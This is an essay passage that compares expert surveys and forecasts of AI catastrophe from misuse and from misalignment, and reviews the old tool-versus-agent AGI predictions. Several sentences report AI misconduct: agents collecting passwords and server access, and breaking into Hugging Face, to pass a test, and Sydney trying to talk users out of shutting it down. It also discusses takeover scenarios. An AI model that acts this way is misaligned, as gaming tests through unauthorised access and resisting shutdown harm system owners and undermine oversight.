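Most surveys divide the dangers of AI by whether a person intends the harm, not by whether the AI is a tool or an agent. Their estimates for misuse are only a rough guide to the danger from tools, because people can also misuse agents, as the spies who directed Claude Code did. Their estimates for misalignment are a better guide to the danger from agents.

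### Two surveys from before the spread of agents

In August 2020, two years before ChatGPT, three researchers sent a questionnaire to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 of them (56%) replied. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) asked them to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and then to estimate the probability of each of these causes:

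| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world |
| Influence-seeking AIs | Training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and people lose control for good |
| Easily measured goals | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence |
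| War | People fight a catastrophic war that wouldn't have been catastrophic without AI |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war |

The median estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other scenarios" it was 20%. The median respondent gave the first three, which all involve AI systems with the wrong goals, a total of 50%. The mean for every scenario was between 15% and 25%, so war and misuse together averaged at least 30%. In 2020, these researchers thought misaligned AI was a more likely cause than war and misuse, but not by a wide margin.

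The respondents also disagreed a lot. For every scenario, at least one gave a probability of 70% or more. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (certain). The question combined catastrophes from too much use of AI with catastrophes from too little, as one of the survey's authors confirmed when a reader asked.

The other survey reached many more people, most of whom don't work on safety. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, wrote to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 of them (15%) replied. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report how 1,345 of them rated eleven worrying scenarios for the next thirty years. These five caused the most concern:

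| Scenario | Share who thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| False information, such as deepfakes, spreads | 86% |
| People manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

None of the five requires an AI that escapes human control, and an AI that only gives advice could contribute to most of them. But this is weak evidence that tools are the greater existential danger. As Grace and colleagues note, people may be concerned about something because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and the survey answers don't show which. Deepfakes, for example, already existed in 2023, and few people expect them to cause extinction on their own.

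The survey also asked about extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Different people received different versions of the question, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) sets out:

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
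| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median estimate of the risk from loss of control is five percentage points higher than the median for the total risk, so subtracting one from the other can't give the risk from misuse. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Naming a particular cause probably made the danger easier to imagine. A difference of a few percentage points in any of these surveys is therefore weak evidence.

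The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven later regretted taking part in the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. I think both are right about different uses of the survey. It shows that many researchers take the risk seriously, but not whether they fear tools or agents.

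Both surveys are now dated. In 2023, respondents estimated, for each of eleven traits, the chance that at least some leading AI systems would have it by 2043. The median estimate was below 50% for only one trait, taking actions to gain power. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were collecting passwords and access to other people's servers, although they did so to pass a test rather than to gain power over people.

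### A newer comparison of misuse and misalignment

The best recent comparison is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts answered the same questions in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. This procedure is meant to remove disagreements that come only from misunderstanding.

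For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. The table gives the average probability of the highest level, "catastrophic", both if organisations and governments add no new safeguards and if they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

| Risk | No new safeguards | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
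| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

The estimate for weapons and cyberattacks, the main misuse category, is only about four percentage points higher than the one for misalignment. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1% to 27.5%, includes the misalignment estimate. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the two estimates come from partly different groups. The weapons category also includes autonomous weapons, which are agents, while "dangerous capabilities" covers misuse, misalignment and accidents.

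When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, more than picked any other risk. Misalignment wasn't among the five most common choices.

"Catastrophic" here covers anything from a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses, up to extinction, so its threshold is far below existential. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* adds that if an event caused several types of harm, experts had to use the most severe rating. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would therefore count. The experts may also have overestimated the probabilities, since even with practical safeguards they gave all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than other experts.

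The choice of experts can also lower the level of concern a survey finds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them.

### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a round from May and June 2026 that came fairly close to asking what will go wrong first. Panelists estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert put it at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the public at 35%.

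If such an event occurs, experts and superforecasters gave it a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. For the experts, this implies an overall chance of very roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The sources they named most often were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

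Forecasters think the first serious AI disaster is at least as likely to be an accident as an attack. But they didn't have to specify whether the AI would be acting or giving advice. A blackout could begin with an agent that controls the grid, or with an engineer who follows a chatbot's bad advice. An event that kills 50 people is also weak evidence of what could kill everyone.

The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population died within five years. These are the median experts' answers for two possible worlds:

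| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts' estimate of the risk over the century is five times as high in the rapid world as in the slow one, but this doesn't isolate the effect of agents, because the AI in the rapid world is also far more capable. A very capable tool might account for some of the extra risk. Sytsma's comparison of Tool World with Agent World has the same flaw. The slow world is more informative, since experts gave even an AI that mainly assists people a 2% chance of contributing to a catastrophe on this scale. That is too high to dismiss, though the slow scenario doesn't rule out agents later in the century.

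These probabilities are much lower than the Delphi study's, mainly because the threshold is much higher. Ten per cent of the world's population is more than 800 million people.

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts expected the risk to rise substantially if language models reached certain scores on tests. The survey had no matching question about agents that act on their own, so its answers can't be used to rank that danger against misuse. There is also some reason to discount the answers, since specialists and superforecasters had expected much more uplift than the Active Site trial found.

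### The first danger and the likeliest catastrophe

None of these surveys includes a direct question about whether tool AI or agent AI will pose existential risk first, though the 2020 survey comes closest. Humanity can go extinct only once, so whatever causes extinction must be the first thing to do so, but something else may have become dangerous earlier.

Suppose tools become capable of causing extinction in 2030 and have a 1% chance of causing it before better defences end the danger in 2035. Agents become capable of causing extinction only in 2035 and have a 9% chance of causing it from then on. In this example, tools pose existential risk five years before agents do, but if extinction happens, an agent is about nine times as likely as a tool to be the cause.

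The researchers in 2020 were estimating something like the nine-to-one ratio. To learn about the five years, a survey would have to ask for the probability of each kind of catastrophe by several dates and separate AI that only advises from AI that acts. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks for several dates, but only for AI as a whole.

### How the old predictions turned out

In April 2023, a little over four months after ChatGPT's release, Ben West asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to judge the argument between Karnofsky, who expected general AI to be a tool by default, and Yudkowsky and Gwern, who didn't. In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, JP Addison answered that both sides had been fairly wrong. Supporters of tool AI hadn't expected one system to be useful for so many things, and the other side hadn't expected such a general system to have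 so little agency. This lack of agency surprised Addison, who had assumed that so much general ability would require it. After rereading Karnofsky, though, Addison thought Karnofsky had predicted the world of 2023 quite well with his narrower claim that general AI needn't be an agent.

Others disagreed that the models lacked agency. A commenter called Habryka pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot, which had tried to talk users out of shutting it down. Addison replied that GPT-4 still needed a lot of coaxing to do things that "should" be easy for an AI that can pass a law school entrance test.

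Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that AI was heading towards agents unless developers coordinated to prevent it. He would count himself very wrong if, in five years, the leading systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions on their own or to learn while in use, and coordination wasn't the reason.

| Prediction | How it looked in April 2023 | How it looks in December 2026 |
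|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: general AI will be a tool by default | Mostly right | Right about the first general systems, wrong about what developers built next |
| Yudkowsky: tools aren't obviously how people will build general AI | Doubtful | Right, but cautious enough to be hard to get wrong |
| Gwern: agents will be more intelligent and worth more than tools | Doubtful | Right about value in software, unsettled elsewhere |
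| Kokotajlo: developers will build agents unless they coordinate not to | Too early to judge | Right, with more than a year to spare |

Models now finish software tasks that take a person about a week. That is enough to bear out Kokotajlo's forecast, which would have been wrong only if they had failed on every count, though it is less clear how far they learn while in use. Addison's verdict was reasonable for 2023 but is now out of date on agency. Addison half expected this, writing that there was plenty of time for AI to become more agentic. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* made a better judgment, crediting Karnofsky with foreseeing something like generative AI but expecting Gwern to be right eventually, because people were already turning these models into agents to make money.

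Gwern's predictions have held up better than Karnofsky's, but not completely. Programmers pay heavily for agents, but hospitals and weather forecasters have mostly bought better tools. The evidence for Gwern's claim about intelligence is also mixed, since the ability to act improved some models in experiments and made others worse. Karnofsky deserves more credit than the table can show, because the same model can still work as a tool or as an agent, much as his short program implied. Another commenter noted that his views had changed a lot since 2012.

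None of this settles whether agents will be the first existential danger. Even if developers build agents everywhere, a person using a tool could still cause the first catastrophe, the possibility that worried Karnofsky more in 2011. RobertM, another commenter in the 2023 discussion, thought the distinction between tools and agents hardly mattered for safety, because a system that makes better plans than people do is aiming at some goal whether or not anybody lets it act. If RobertM is right, we can learn little from the spread of agents about when the danger began.

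Nate Soares used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice to illustrate an older prediction about how agents would go wrong. In the story, Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. An agent that maximises the probability of a full cauldron never has a reason to stop, because a little more water always makes success slightly more certain. A LessWrong commenter objected in 2023 that a robot running on a language model would use common sense and just fill the cauldron, and that this should make people more hesitant about the old arguments.

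The commenter was right about everyday requests. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 kept searching for answers that most of them already had. They had misjudged how the test worked rather than taken an instruction too literally, but from the outside their behavior looked much like the broom's.
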